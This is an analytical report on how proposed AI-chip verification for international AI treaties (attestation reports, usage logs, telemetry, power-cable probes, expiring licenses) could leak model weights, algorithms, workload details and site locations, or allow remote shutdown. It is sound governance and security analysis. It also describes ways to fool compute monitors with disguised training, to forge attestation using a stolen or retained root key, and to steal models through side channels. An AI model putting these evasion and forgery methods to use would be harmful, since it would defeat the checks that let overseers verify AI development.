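# What AI chip verification could leak or sabotage: model weights, algorithms, workload data, site locations and remote shutdown

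## What chip-based verification is and what the inspected state stands to lose

Chip-based verification is a set of proposed methods for using computer hardware to check whether a state is keeping an agreement to limit artificial intelligence. The hardware is the AI accelerator, or AI chip, a processor built for the calculations that train and run AI models. The largest models need a great many of these chips. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives more than 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips as an example of what a leading developer uses for training. Chips are the obvious thing to check because each is a physical object in one place and only a few companies can make the advanced ones, whereas anyone can copy data and algorithms and send them around the world.

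### Two parties with opposite needs

Suppose two rival states agree not to train models above a certain size. One of them has a cluster of 100,000 AI chips, wired together to work as one machine, and must show the other that it trained no forbidden model on this cluster in the past three months. In this report, the state that must show this is the inspected state, and the state or international body that checks it is the inspecting state. Much of the technical literature uses "Prover" and "Verifier", terms that Baker, Kulp and colleagues borrow from computer security in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025).

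Harack, Trager and colleagues point out in *Verification for International AI Governance* that a state can show it has a capability by using it, but may need a mass of evidence to show that it lacks one. One way around this is for the state to account for enough of a known supply of chip time that too little remains for a violation. Over 90 days, 100,000 chips supply 216 million chip-hours. If the inspected state explains 95 percent of them, the remaining 5 percent is 10.8 million chip-hours, as much as 5,000 chips running continuously for the whole period. The state therefore has to explain nearly everything its chips do. In an honest state, nearly all of that is lawful, such as training commercial models, answering customers' questions and perhaps some work for the army, so the secrets at risk are mainly about permitted work.

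The inspecting state needs to trust the reading, and the inspected state needs to trust that the equipment taking it does nothing else. This report is about the second need. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) includes both in its requirements for a device meant to monitor data centers of about 100,000 chips or more. The inspected state must not be able to hide significant amounts of information in the traffic the device monitors, and the inspecting state must not be able to extract proprietary information from it.

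It is hard to meet, because a chip can pass every ordinary test and still contain a hidden function. A case study in *VeriChat* (2026), a paper on a tool for checking chip designs, describes part of an encryption circuit to which somebody has added a small detector. When the detector receives three particular bytes in a row, the circuit leaks the secret key through a status light over eight clock cycles. Standard acceptance tests offer almost no protection against changes that leave normal behavior intact, according to *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (2026), and buyers apply the thorough tests only to small samples.

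The most advanced chips are the hardest to check. Harack and colleagues judge it infeasible to check the whole structure of a finished leading-edge chip, and the techniques that might do it would destroy the chip. They also raise the possibility that one state secretly modifies chips before delivering them to another. A 2026 survey by Ilhan and colleagues, cited by Cankaya and colleagues, finds that no single technique gives enough assurance about a chip against a highly capable adversary. This kind of flaw also can't be patched once the chip is in use.

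Such fears have damaged inspection regimes before. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal verification protocol, partly because, as Harack and colleagues recount, effective checks would have required inspectors to gather information about the civilian biotechnology industry, possibly including trade secrets. Saddam Hussein obstructed United Nations inspectors because he feared that foreign powers would use what they learned about his security apparatus to attack his regime. Harack and colleagues call this problem the transparency-security tradeoff. It is mild when a check reveals little beyond compliance, and it disappears when the other side's intelligence services already know whatever the check would reveal.

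### What the chips would do, and who could abuse it

Researchers have proposed five main functions for chips or for equipment attached to them:

- Attestation: the chip sends a cryptographically signed report of its identity and the software loaded on it.
- Usage logs: the chip or the cluster keeps a record of what it has computed, for later checking.
- Protected testing: the inspecting state has tests run on a secret model inside hardware that conceals the model, and receives only the results.
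- Location verification: trusted servers at known places, called landmark servers, time the chip's replies, and since no signal outruns light, a fast reply puts an upper limit on the chip's distance.
- Operating licenses: the chip slows down or stops unless it holds a signed permission that expires and needs renewal.

Proposed treaties often include such functions. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements. Seven include a registry of chip locations, four include on-chip verification, and six include either a kill switch or a license that the chip enforces. The comparison covers only technical feasibility and leaves out sovereignty, which is what the inspected state's objections are about.

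The inspecting state is the most obvious suspect. It helps choose the tests and receives the reports, and it might use this legitimate access to learn more than was agreed. Baker and colleagues warn that, without strong precautions, a monitoring device could contain hidden functions for espionage or sabotage.

The chip's maker may be in an even stronger position, because it designed the circuits and normally approves the software that controls them. Its home government may be able to compel it to help. That government may also be the inspecting state, as it would be if the United States checked a Chinese cluster of American chips. Chinese regulators raised a suspicion of this kind about Nvidia's H20 chip in 2025.

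Outsiders who break in are also a danger, even if both governments and the chip maker behave perfectly, because a port or key that exists for verification also works for anyone who gains access to it. Baker and colleagues cite a graduate student who broke a certified Intel security module in 2020, and Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found during 2024 in its own and AMD's hardware protections.

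### The secrets and their sizes

The most valuable commercial secret on a cluster is usually a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who has the weights and the model's code can run the model. Algorithms include the model's structure, the training procedure, and the settings that the developer found through long and expensive experiments. Training data may include licensed, private or classified material. User data is what people and institutions type into the model and what they get back. Cryptographic keys are secret numbers that unlock protected data or prove who sent a message. The last two secrets are the site's location and whether it does military work.

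These differ enormously in size, which determines how much data would have to leak to expose them. The table gives rough estimates in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question.

| Secret | Approximate size in bits | What a rival gains |
|---|---|---|
| Training data (20 trillion word fragments at 4 bytes each) | 6 × 10¹⁴ | Material for training a similar model, and knowledge of the owner's sources |
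| Model weights (1 trillion numbers at 1 byte each, or 1 terabyte) | 8 × 10¹² | A working copy of the model without the cost of training it |
| Training code (about 10 megabytes) | 10⁸ | The methods, ready to use |
| One user's long conversation (about 10 kilobytes) | 10⁵ | Business plans, personal details or official business |
| One algorithmic idea or set of training settings (a paragraph) | a few thousand | A shortcut past months of experiments |
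| A secret cryptographic key | 256 | The power to read protected data, or to sign reports or software in the owner's name |
| A site's location, to within about 10 meters | 42 | A target for spying, sabotage or missiles |
| Whether the site does military work | 1 | Knowledge of which site to watch or strike first |

The 42 bits are about the number of yes-or-no answers needed to pick out one ten-meter by ten-meter square on the Earth's surface. That surface is about 510 trillion square meters, or about 5 trillion such squares.

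A secret can be valuable even if it takes very little data to reveal. Limiting the volume of outgoing data can make stealing a terabyte of weights very slow, as later calculations of transmission time show, but it does almost nothing to protect the small secrets in the table's bottom rows. Reporting that a site does military work takes a single bit, the same as reporting that it complied, which the inspecting state is entitled to know. If a test is worded so that only a military workload fails it, the result reveals whether the site does military work. Protecting small secrets therefore requires controlling which questions the inspecting state may ask, as well as how many bits it gets back.

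Experts disagree about how sensitive chip locations are. Baker and colleagues consider declarations about how a state uses its chips far more sensitive than those about where the chips are. In their framework, usage declarations would contain model weights, data and training code, which have direct economic value to a competitor. They add that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were, despite the risk of targeting. Harack and colleagues put more weight on location. They argue that a military that regards chips as a crucial part of its power will not want the other side to be able to find all of them.

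Both can be right, because they have different sites in mind. A huge commercial data center is hard to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI used permits, company documents and satellite images to locate facilities holding 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, and it was looking only for large facilities. Declaring the address of a site on that list reveals little, but the address of a military cluster in an unmarked building may be more useful to an enemy than the code.

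### Three kinds of harm

Abuse of verification can hurt the inspected state by disclosing sensitive information, exposing the state to attack, or stopping it from using its chips. People who discuss "back doors" tend to treat these harms as one problem, although they require different defenses.

Disclosure means that a rival learns a secret. A state can replace a stolen key, but disclosure is often permanent, as when a rival copies the state's model weights.

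Exposure to attack means that the inspection makes a later attack easier, even if nothing of commercial value has leaked. A missile planner can use a data center's coordinates, and an intruder can use a list of its software versions to choose which known flaws to try. Each new device installed inside also gives an intruder another possible way in. The loss may come years after the inspection or not at all.

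Loss of use means that the chips slow down or stop when their owner needs them. Remote disablement is loss of use that someone causes from afar, by sending a command or withholding a license. Either can harm the owner even if nobody steals anything. The timing matters more than the duration, because a one-day interruption that would be a nuisance in peacetime could be a disaster at the start of a war.

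To guard against both data theft and sabotage by remote command, Baker and colleagues suggest keeping monitoring devices off the internet in many cases, so that a device cannot easily transmit to the inspecting state and the inspecting state cannot easily message many devices at once. But a chip with an expiring license stops working if no renewal arrives, even if nobody sends it a command. Disconnecting the chip makes this more likely unless someone brings in the new license by hand. A measure that protects the model weights can therefore leave the inspected state more exposed to a shutdown.

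One harm can also lead to another. The secret key used to approve a chip's software is a few hundred bits long. Someone who steals it and finds a way to deliver software to the chips can load a version that copies the model weights or shuts the chips down.

### Hashes, signatures, firmware and secure boot

Nearly every mechanism in this field rests on a few tools from cryptography and chip security.

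A hash is a short fingerprint of a piece of data, commonly 256 bits long regardless of the data's size. Changing one letter of a file gives a completely different hash, and the file cannot practically be reconstructed from its hash. A state can therefore commit to a record without revealing it. In the design of Cankaya and colleagues, the inspecting state receives only hashes of the traffic entering and leaving a data center. It later picks some of the hashes at random, and the inspected state must supply the matching originals to a protected facility, which checks them without showing them to the inspectors.

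Picking records at random keeps the number of checks small. If a fraction *p* of the records is false, *k* random checks catch at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. If one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 checks have a 96 percent chance of catching at least one, however many records there are. The inspected state can therefore keep most of its data to itself.

Nobody can run a hash backwards, but anybody can guess an input, hash it and compare the results. A plain hash therefore doesn't protect a secret that has few enough possible values to try them all. A 42-bit location has about 4 trillion possible values, which one good graphics card can try in minutes, so a state that published the plain hash of a site's coordinates would in effect publish the coordinates. Mixing a long secret random number into the data before hashing makes guessing infeasible.

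A digital signature shows who issued a message and that nobody has altered it since. The signer has two linked numbers, a private key that makes signatures and a public key that anyone can use to check them. In attestation, the chip signs its report and the inspecting state checks the signature. Trust in all the other signatures depends on the root key, a secret key built into the chip or held by its maker.

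A signature proves only that someone with the private key signed the message, not that the message is true. Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) identifies the chip's private key as the main weak point of remote location checks, because anyone who extracts it can fake the chip's location. The paper is concerned with a cheating owner, but a maker that kept copies of its chips' keys could also forge reports that make an innocent state look guilty.

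Firmware is the low-level software that starts a chip and controls its basic operation. At startup, secure boot checks the signature on the chip's system software, including the firmware, and blocks anything that the approved signer has not signed. This helps the inspecting state because the chip will keep running the software that produces the logs and reports. The risk to the inspected state depends on who the approved signer is, which is usually the chip's maker. Baker and colleagues note that if the parties do not trust the maker, they may be able to transfer the power of approval to a chosen inspector. That could be worse for the inspected state, since approved software can still leak secrets or shut the chip down. One remedy is to let both states read the firmware and to require both signatures before any chip accepts it, but each state could then veto urgent security fixes.

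Confidential computing builds on secure boot. The hardware hides code and data while processing them, even from the computer's operator. Two parties can then agree on a program, feed their secrets into it and receive only the result. Most proposals for protected testing rely on this. The alternative is a trusted cluster, a small computing site that both sides secure and from which little information can leave.

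### Designs written for export control

Many of the designs that treaty planners now discuss began as ways to enforce export controls. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China and wants to know whether the chips it does allow abroad stay where they should. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Washington think tank CNAS, presented export control as the promising near-term use for on-chip governance mechanisms and international agreements as a later one. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) divides export verification into checks on location, user and use, which the US Bureau of Industry and Security, the exporting companies or accredited auditors would carry out. Avellar and Grunewald also expect that these methods could later help monitor international agreements.

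Moving from export control to a reciprocal treaty is a large step because export control is one-sided. The buyer accepts conditions to get the chips, and the seller's government opens none of its own data centers in return. Under a reciprocal treaty, each side inspects the other and is inspected itself, so each has a selfish reason to want equipment that cannot spy.

Verifying a treaty on training also takes deeper checks than enforcing export controls. An exporter can compare a customer's declared purpose with its line of business without seeing any code, but treaty inspectors have to establish what the chips actually computed, which involves the weights and algorithms. An American company's control over the keys is convenient for American export officials, but it may be the best reason for a Chinese official to refuse a treaty.

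Export control and treaty verification also face different opponents. Export control mostly faces smugglers and front companies, and it is useful even if it only makes evasion expensive. Scher and Thiergart assume that attempts to defeat a treaty would come from well-resourced states. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, sorts 20 hardware mechanisms by readiness and finds that those most needed for treaties, such as counting computations on the chip and proving cryptographically what a training run did, are the least mature. Because nobody can promise hardware that resists all tampering, Ansari proposes a standard under which tampering must leave visible traces. That would reassure the inspecting state, but the inspected state still would not learn from it what the untampered chip was built to do.

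How invasive a check seems depends on what the inspected state wants to protect. Avellar and Grunewald judge invasiveness by the access a check requires. By that measure, they reasonably rate location checks by signal timing as not invasive, because nobody has to enter the building. A defense ministry that wants to keep the building's location secret would rate the same check very differently.

Diplomats have so far kept export control apart from talks on AI safety. The United States left chip export controls out of the AI incident alert system it proposed to China in September 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). Later that month the two governments agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The engineering is harder to separate,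 because a chip that signs a location report for an American export license could sign the same report for a treaty, with the same key from the same maker.

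## What a chip's signed report about itself gives away

Nvidia already builds a signing key into each of its data center GPUs (graphics processing units, its AI chips). The key is meant to let a company that rents a chip in someone else's data center check that the operator has not tampered with it. The renter gives nothing away by reading the chip's signed report, because the workload is its own. Under a treaty, the inspected state would be sending the same details to a rival.

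### How the chip proves what it is

Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, worked out the process on an Nvidia H100, partly by intercepting messages between the chip and its software. It runs as follows:

1. During manufacture, Nvidia burns a secret key, different for every chip, into the silicon. It also issues a certificate, a signed statement that the matching public key belongs to a genuine Nvidia GPU.
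2. At startup, the chip hashes its firmware. These hashes are called measurements. The chip mixes them with its built-in secret to make a further key, the attestation key, which will sign its reports.
3. The verifier, a checking program, follows a chain of five certificates from the attestation key up to Nvidia's root certificate. It uses its own copy of the root certificate, in case someone has tampered with the one on the server, and asks an Nvidia service whether Nvidia has revoked any of the others.
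4. The verifier sends the chip a random number, called a nonce. The chip has to put the nonce in its report, as *EnclaveX* (2026) describes, so nobody can pass off an old report as a new one.
5. The chip signs and returns the report. It holds 64 measurement records and a block of data identifying the firmware and driver, the software through which the server controls the GPU.
6. The verifier downloads the correct values from Nvidia and compares them with the measurements. If any differ, the chip fails.

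The process is the same for a single chip of the newer Blackwell generation, according to Nvidia's *Blackwell Single GPU Attestation Example*.

The GPU's report covers the GPU's own firmware and settings and does not identify the AI model. The server's main processor makes a separate report on the software loaded at launch, and *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a remote check that uses both reports. A hash of the model appears only if the system's designers include one, which a treaty on models would probably require.

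### What the fields reveal

Nvidia's *GPU Claims* lists 31 fields that the verifier can return for each GPU. Most record whether a step of the check succeeded, such as whether a certificate was still valid, and a rival could learn very little from them. The table lists the more informative ones.

| Field | Content | What the inspecting state can learn |
|---|---|---|
| `ueid` | The chip's unique identifier | Which chip this is, at every later check |
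| `hwmodel` | The GPU model | The chip's speed, and the fleet's total computing power once it has a count |
| Driver and vBIOS versions | Version numbers of the driver and startup firmware, such as 550.90.07 | Which known flaws the site has not yet fixed |
| `measres` | Whether the measurements match Nvidia's values | Possible tampering, or a harmless hardware change |
| `secboot` | Whether secure boot is on | Whether the chip refuses unsigned firmware |
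| `dbgstat` | Whether debugging functions are on | Whether there may be an easier way into the chip |
| `x-nvidia-gpu-switch-pdis` (optional) | Identifiers of the GPU's links to switch chips | Which GPUs share a server |
| `eat_nonce` | The verifier's random number | That the report is fresh |

The identifier is the most damaging part of the report over time, because it links all of a chip's reports to one another. Removing it would not help much, because the certificate needed to check the signature is also unique to the chip.

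The chip's maker learns the identifier too. According to the privacy notice in Nvidia's *Introduction* to its cloud checking service, the company collects the unique identity of each GPU along with IP addresses, which often reveal roughly where a computer is. Using another company's service doesn't necessarily avoid this. Intel's, for example, forwards the GPU's evidence to Nvidia's.

Version numbers are harder to leave out. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, argues that reports need them because an inspector should stop trusting a chip as soon as its firmware has a known flaw. But version numbers in repeated reports show how long a site takes to install fixes. If it usually takes 40 days, an attacker can expect about that long to exploit the next flaw after it becomes public.

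The measurements can reveal things nobody meant to report. Some GPUs in Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, permanently switch off faulty memory channels, and Nvidia warns that this changes the measurements, so raw reports may contain traces of a chip's repairs. Nvidia's reference files identify many measurements only by number, so the inspected state can't easily tell what it is disclosing.

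### What 10,000 chips reveal in six months

Suppose a site has 10,000 GPUs, each of which sends a full report every day. On January 1 the inspecting state counts 10,000 identifiers. If the optional link field is on, it can also group them into 1,250 servers of eight GPUs each. It then uses Gloria Z's round figure of 10¹⁵ operations per second per chip to calculate that the site could perform almost 10²⁴ operations a day.

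On July 1 the site's reports contain 12,400 chip identifiers, of which 9,800 are old and 2,600 are new. The site has grown by 24 percent from 10,000 chips, and 200 of the original chips are no longer there. Eighty of those appear in reports from another site. The other 120 have broken down, or the state has sold them or moved them somewhere secret.

Suppose the treaty adds a hash of the loaded model to each report. Until early March, 8,000 chips report the same hash. On March 4, 160 of them switch to a new one, and by March 25 all 8,000 have. The inspecting state can infer that its rival began testing a new model on March 4 and released it fully within three weeks, perhaps before any public announcement. If the new hash then appears at a military site, the inspecting state also knows that the army uses this company's model.

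How much of this is a real loss depends on the treaty. A treaty that limits computing power has to make its parties disclose their number of chips anyway, and inspectors would want to know about the missing 120. The reports also reveal the release date and the army's choice of supplier, which the treaty doesn't need and which could do harm. O'Gara and colleagues warn that developers who learn of a competitor's breakthrough may speed up their own work.

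The inspecting state can estimate the size of the fleet even if it checks only a sample of chips at a time. It takes two random samples and counts how many identifiers appear in both. Biologists estimate fish populations in the same way. With samples of *n*₁ and *n*₂ chips and an overlap of *m*, the estimated total is *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*. If the state sees 500 chips in January and 500 in February, and 25 appear in both samples, the estimate is 500 × 500 / 25 = 10,000 chips, typically with an error of about 20 percent.

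### Hashes with and without salt

The inspecting state in this example never saw the model, but it could tell whether two sites had the same model, and whether a model had changed, just by comparing plain hashes.

The verifier can also test guesses about which model a site runs, as it could with the site's coordinates. If it suspects that the site runs one of 1,000 publicly available models, it can download and hash them all, then check whether any hash matches the one in the chip's report.

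A salted commitment prevents both kinds of inference. The inspected state picks a secret random number *r*, called the salt, and reports the hash of *r* joined to the model file *m*:

*C* = *H*(*r* ‖ *m*)

A 256-bit salt is too long to guess. The state also cannot later substitute a different file, because finding another file and salt with the same hash is infeasible. If inspectors choose to check this commitment, the state reveals *r* and *m* only to a protected facility, which recomputes *C*.

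The state needs a fresh salt for every site and every report. If it uses one salt everywhere, identical models again produce identical commitments. A dishonest chip that picks its own salt could hide a message in the supposedly random number.

The inspecting state cannot compare a salted hash with a list of approved models by itself. It needs the protected facility or a cryptographic proof. Salting is also unsuitable for firmware, because the purpose of that check is to compare the hash with known values. Gloria Z warns that if designers try to hide more by leaving parts of the model out of the hash, two very different models could have the same hash.

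### Reports that disclose less

An ordinary signature identifies the chip that produced it, while a group signature shows only that the signer belongs to a group, such as the chips registered to the inspected state. The group's manager can usually still identify the signer, so a chip manufacturer that manages the group can track every chip in it.

Direct anonymous attestation prevents anyone from identifying which chip signed a report. An issuer checks the chip once and gives it a membership credential. The chip can then prove that it has a credential without showing which one. The standard for Trusted Platform Modules, the small security chips in many personal computers, includes a version of this method. An Nvidia GPU as described above signs with keys certified as belonging to that specific chip, so it would need at least new firmware to do the same.

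If the reports are completely anonymous, inspectors can't use them to count chips. A state could move 3,000 of its 10,000 chips to a secret site and have the other 7,000 send extra reports to make up the difference.

Direct anonymous attestation has an option that largely solves this. Both states agree on a label for each inspection round, such as "March 2027 count", and convert it to a number *B*. Each chip uses its secret number *f* to compute a pseudonym *K* = *B*^*f*, in a kind of arithmetic that makes it impractical to recover *f* from *K*. The chip also proves that *f* belongs to a valid credential. A chip that reports twice in March produces the same pseudonym twice, so the inspecting state can count 10,000 different chips. When the label changes in April, all the pseudonyms change too, and nobody can match them to March's.

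The inspecting state can no longer compare the chips with sales records, or notice if the inspected state has sold 200 of them and bought 200 others. The inspected state has to keep the rest of the report uniform across its chips, because if only one chip in the country has a certain driver version, its reports are easy to recognize whatever signature it uses.

The inspected state could instead run the check on its own server, so that the detailed reports never leave the site. Nvidia offers a local verifier, but Nvidia's *Architecture Overview* says the company's servers provide the reference values and a revocation service. On the H100, Gu and colleagues found that the verifier queries Nvidia about each certificate in the chain, including the one that identifies the chip. Downloading a complete list of revoked certificates would keep private which ones are being checked. The inspecting state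 would have to trust a server that its rival controls, so it would want that server to attest that it was running a checking program both sides had approved. The inspecting state would then see one machine's identity instead of 10,000.

Such a server could return only "approved" or "not approved". Nvidia's result format already separates an overall token from the detailed results for each device. But the overall token contains a hash of the details, which a treaty version should remove or salt. To keep a count, the two states could add a line with the number of chips that passed.

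Even a pass-or-fail answer leaks information if the inspecting state alone decides what counts as approved. Suppose the site could be running any of 16 firmware versions. The inspecting state approves eight of them and sees whether the site passes, which rules out half the versions. It then approves half of those that remain and checks again. After four rounds, it knows which version the site is running. Both sides therefore need to agree on the approved list in advance and limit how often it changes.

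A one-word report of failure can also make an honest state look guilty. For example, the memory repairs on Hopper GPUs change the chip's measurements, and drivers before version r550.127.05 do not recognize the new measurements as legitimate, so a properly repaired chip fails. To clear itself, the state would have to release the details that the report was meant to protect. A treaty could have a protected facility investigate failures, which would limit the disclosure to a few chips.

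### Who controls the root key

All these designs depend on whoever certifies the chips, which today is the maker. Gloria Z points out that anyone who has a chip's key, or who can certify a new key, can in principle produce a valid report with any content, without having the chip. The nonce doesn't prevent this, because the forger can include it in the report.

In a reciprocal treaty where both sides use American chips, only the American side would have this power. With Nvidia's help, the American government could forge clean reports for its own sites and damning ones for Chinese sites. The maker can also make genuine chips fail verification by revoking their certificates or changing the reference values. Gloria Z calls trust in the chip makers' root keys the biggest open question for using such reports in a treaty.

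More than one authority may be able to certify chips. Nvidia (2026) describes a root key, an intermediate authority at headquarters, and, for each manufacturing facility, further authorities that certify a security chip in the company's switch trays, which connect GPUs. Someone who took over one of these could certify a device that does not exist.

The authority to certify chips could, in principle, move away from Nvidia. A draft standard from the Open Compute Project, an industry group that publishes data center designs, describes how a chip's new owner can issue a certificate for it under the owner's own root key. The draft's contributors include engineers from Nvidia, AMD, Google and Broadcom. A chip can hold certificates from several authorities at once, and each verifier chooses which root to trust. The draft is meant for data center operators and their tenants, but a body run jointly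 by two states could also issue certificates this way. It could require both states to approve each one, so Nvidia could no longer certify invented chips by itself.

This doesn't help if the maker kept copies of the keys inside real chips. The draft proposes certifying a key that depends partly on a random number programmed into the chip after delivery. Each state could supply part of that number, so neither would know all of it. A copy of the factory secret would then not be enough to forge a report.

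The joint body could also certify a key that depends on the firmware's hash. If the firmware changes, the key changes too and no longer matches the certificate. A valid signature therefore shows that the approved firmware is still in place, so the report doesn't need to include a version number. However, every firmware update, including urgent security fixes, would require a new certificate.

The two states would still have to trust the maker when they certify a chip, because until then the maker's word is the main evidence that the chip is genuine. They would also have to trust circuits that outsiders can't examine. Gu and colleagues found conflicting accounts of which of two processors inside the GPU produces the report, and could not settle the question because the firmware is closed.

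The draft is also unfinished. It doesn't explain how to revoke certificates, and its section on confidential computing is blank. Nvidia (2026) does not support anyone else's attestation certificates in the separate security chips that guard components such as its NVLink switches. For now, moving the root of trust to a joint body would need Nvidia's cooperation, and the US government is better placed than any other to demand it.

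## What usage logs and sensor readings reveal about a workload

A chip's signed report identifies the chip and its software. It doesn't show whether the chip was used for the past three months to answer customers' questions or to train a forbidden model. For that, treaty proposals rely on usage logs and on sensors that measure the hardware from outside. The records range from a count of hours worked to copies of the model's weights. More detailed records make a violation harder to hide, but they also let a rival learn more about work that the treaty allows.

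### Chip-hours and operation counts

The least detailed useful record is the number of hours that chips spent working. According to Ansari, cloud companies already log these chip-hours, along with chip types, network layout, power draw and traffic, for purposes such as billing and fraud detection. An inspecting state could get its own count of hours from electricity meters on the servers.

It then compares those hours with the work that the inspected state has declared, which is called compute accounting. One version that Baker and colleagues describe uses this formula:

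chip-hours explained = declared operations / (peak operations per hour × utilization)

Utilization is the share of a chip's top speed that goes into useful calculation. It can range from below 1 percent to about 90 percent, and training commonly reaches about 50 percent.

Suppose the operator of the 100,000-chip cluster from the opening example declares one training run of 1.27 × 10²⁶ operations, and each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations per second. If the inspecting state assumes 50 percent utilization, it will calculate that the run took about 71 million chip-hours. If the site's engineers actually achieved 40 percent, the run took 88 million. The gap of almost 18 million is larger than the 10.8 million chip-hours that made up 5 percent of the cluster's time, so an honest site would appear to be hiding something.

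To clear itself, the site would have to disclose its utilization, which shows how good its engineers are. Baker and colleagues suggest that the inspecting state could help the site reach the assumed efficiency, though they recognize that this would transfer technology. It might also put a rival's engineers in contact with the site's software.

The operation count also reveals the approximate size of the model. For each word fragment, training takes about six operations per weight: two to make a prediction and four to work out how to correct the weights. Dividing 1.27 × 10²⁶ operations by six and by 20 trillion word fragments gives a model of about a trillion weights. A rival that doesn't know the amount of data can assume a standard ratio of data to weights, such as that of Chinchilla, a 2022 DeepMind model. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) projects the same 1.27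 × 10²⁶ operations for a trillion-weight model trained at that ratio. The estimate is rougher for models that use only some of their weights at a time.

Dates can be as sensitive as quantities. If 6,000 chips are switched from commercial to classified work one day in March, a daily record shows when a secret project began and how big it is. A single total for the 90 days would show only that some classified work took place, which may be enough for the accounting.

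### Readings from the chip's own sensors

Chips also supply their operators with continuous readings about their condition, known as telemetry. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used nine such readings, including power, temperature, memory in use and traffic to and from the rest of the server. The readings were taken once a second and can be collected without touching the chip. From 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia GPU, they built a classifier that separated AI training from other work with 98.2 percent accuracy and mistook other work for training 3.06 percent of the time. Detection fell to between 43 and 87 percent when someone hiding training had studied an earlier version of the classifier and used a disguise that the new version had not been trained on.

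Rahman and Tajdari call this telemetry privacy-preserving because the readings contain no weights, training data or code. This is largely right for the weights. Nine 16-bit readings a second come to 144 bits per second per chip. Even if every bit encoded part of the model, 10,000 chips would need 64 days to log one copy of a trillion-weight model, and genuine readings contain almost no information about individual weights.

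The readings carry information about the model's size and how it runs. If a model runs on eight chips and occupies 100 gigabytes on each, it has at most 800 billion weights of one byte. The classifier also learned to recognize the communication between chips when a model of 7 to 70 billion weights is split among them, so telemetry contains traces of how the site divides the work. More detailed counters allow finer distinctions. Rahman and Tajdari describe an earlier system, WAVE, that used 24 counters for each small program on the chip and distinguished families of inference work (running a finished model rather than training one) with 87 to 93 percent accuracy. WAVE made the work take 13 to 54 times as long, which would rule it out for constant monitoring.

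Repeated false alarms may also force a state to disclose secrets that its telemetry doesn't contain. At a false-alarm rate of 3.06 percent, an honest site with 10,000 chips serving customers would have about 300 chips that appear to be training in any 30-second window. Raising the alarm threshold would reduce that number, but more real training would go undetected. Baker and colleagues propose a series of responses to ambiguous findings, which starts with requests for clarification and can end with the inspecting state reading the other side's code.

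The inspecting state also has reason to distrust telemetry, because the operator's software reads the counters and the operator could invent the numbers or replay an old recording. Rahman and Tajdari say that their results hold against such an operator only if the hardware protects the counters and signs the readings. The system would then depend again on the chip's root key and whoever controls it.

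### Probes on the power cable

Inspectors who distrust a chip's own readings can take measurements from outside it, if they have physical access. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cable of one Nvidia H200. They made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models of 4 to 21 billion weights and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, even for models that were not in its training data. The result may not carry over to other chips, because they tested only one GPU.

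The recordings contain more detail than those three categories. A training step has a forward pass, a backward pass and a weight update, and the update causes a recognizable dip in the current. The dip is shorter with low-rank adaptation, a method that changes only a small fraction of the weights. A rival with the full recording might therefore notice that a developer had changed its training method.

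Other researchers have used physical traces to steal models. Rahman and Tajdari report that Maia and colleagues showed in 2022 that the magnetic field around a GPU's power cables reveals a neural network's structure. Gargiulo and Kulp cite several studies that recovered model structures and weights. Two of these, from 2026, have "long-range" and "far field" in their titles, so a thief may not always need to touch the hardware.

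Users' conversations are also at risk. Many large models are mixtures of experts, which send each word fragment to a few specialized parts of the network. Gargiulo and Kulp cite two studies that reconstructed users' text from information about which parts processed it. A usage log that recorded this routing, perhaps to let inspectors repeat the calculation exactly, could be nearly as sensitive as the conversations.

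If a treaty put probes on every power cable, a thief could use the same probes as the inspectors. The probe in Gargiulo and Kulp's study took 10 million readings per second, about a million times as many as the telemetry study used. But their classifier worked almost as well after they reduced the data 256-fold, and most of the useful signal lay below 20,000 cycles per second. The two states could therefore agree on a slower instrument and build the speed limit into its circuits, so that a software update couldn't raise it later. However, nobody has shown that the slower signal would be useless to a thief.

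Another approach needs no examples of forbidden work. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded the supply current of one H200 during permitted work and had a monitor flag anything different. The recordings lasted 23.4 hours and used a small model of 168 million weights. The monitor flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second windows that contained training, including training under five kinds of disguise, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. Kimpson did not test whether an operator could evade the monitor by adapting the disguise to it.

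This method is awkward for the inspected state because it reacts to anything new. When Kimpson left the processing of users' prompts out of the reference recordings, the monitor flagged every window of it. A company that introduces a new kind of service, or an army that starts a new project, would set off the alarm within seconds and have to explain itself.

A small amount of contamination can also spoil the reference recordings. Adding 18 windows recorded during training to the 340 that set the alarm threshold left the monitor unable to detect one form of hidden training. The inspecting state would therefore want to supervise while every permitted workload is recorded on the inspected state's own chips.

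### What averaging hides

A meter on a building's main power cable is less intrusive than a probe on each chip. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulates what such a meter could detect. Large training runs proceed in steps of about a second. In each step, the chips calculate at high power, then draw less while they exchange results, so the building's power use rises and falls rhythmically. Inference has no such steady rhythm in the simulation.

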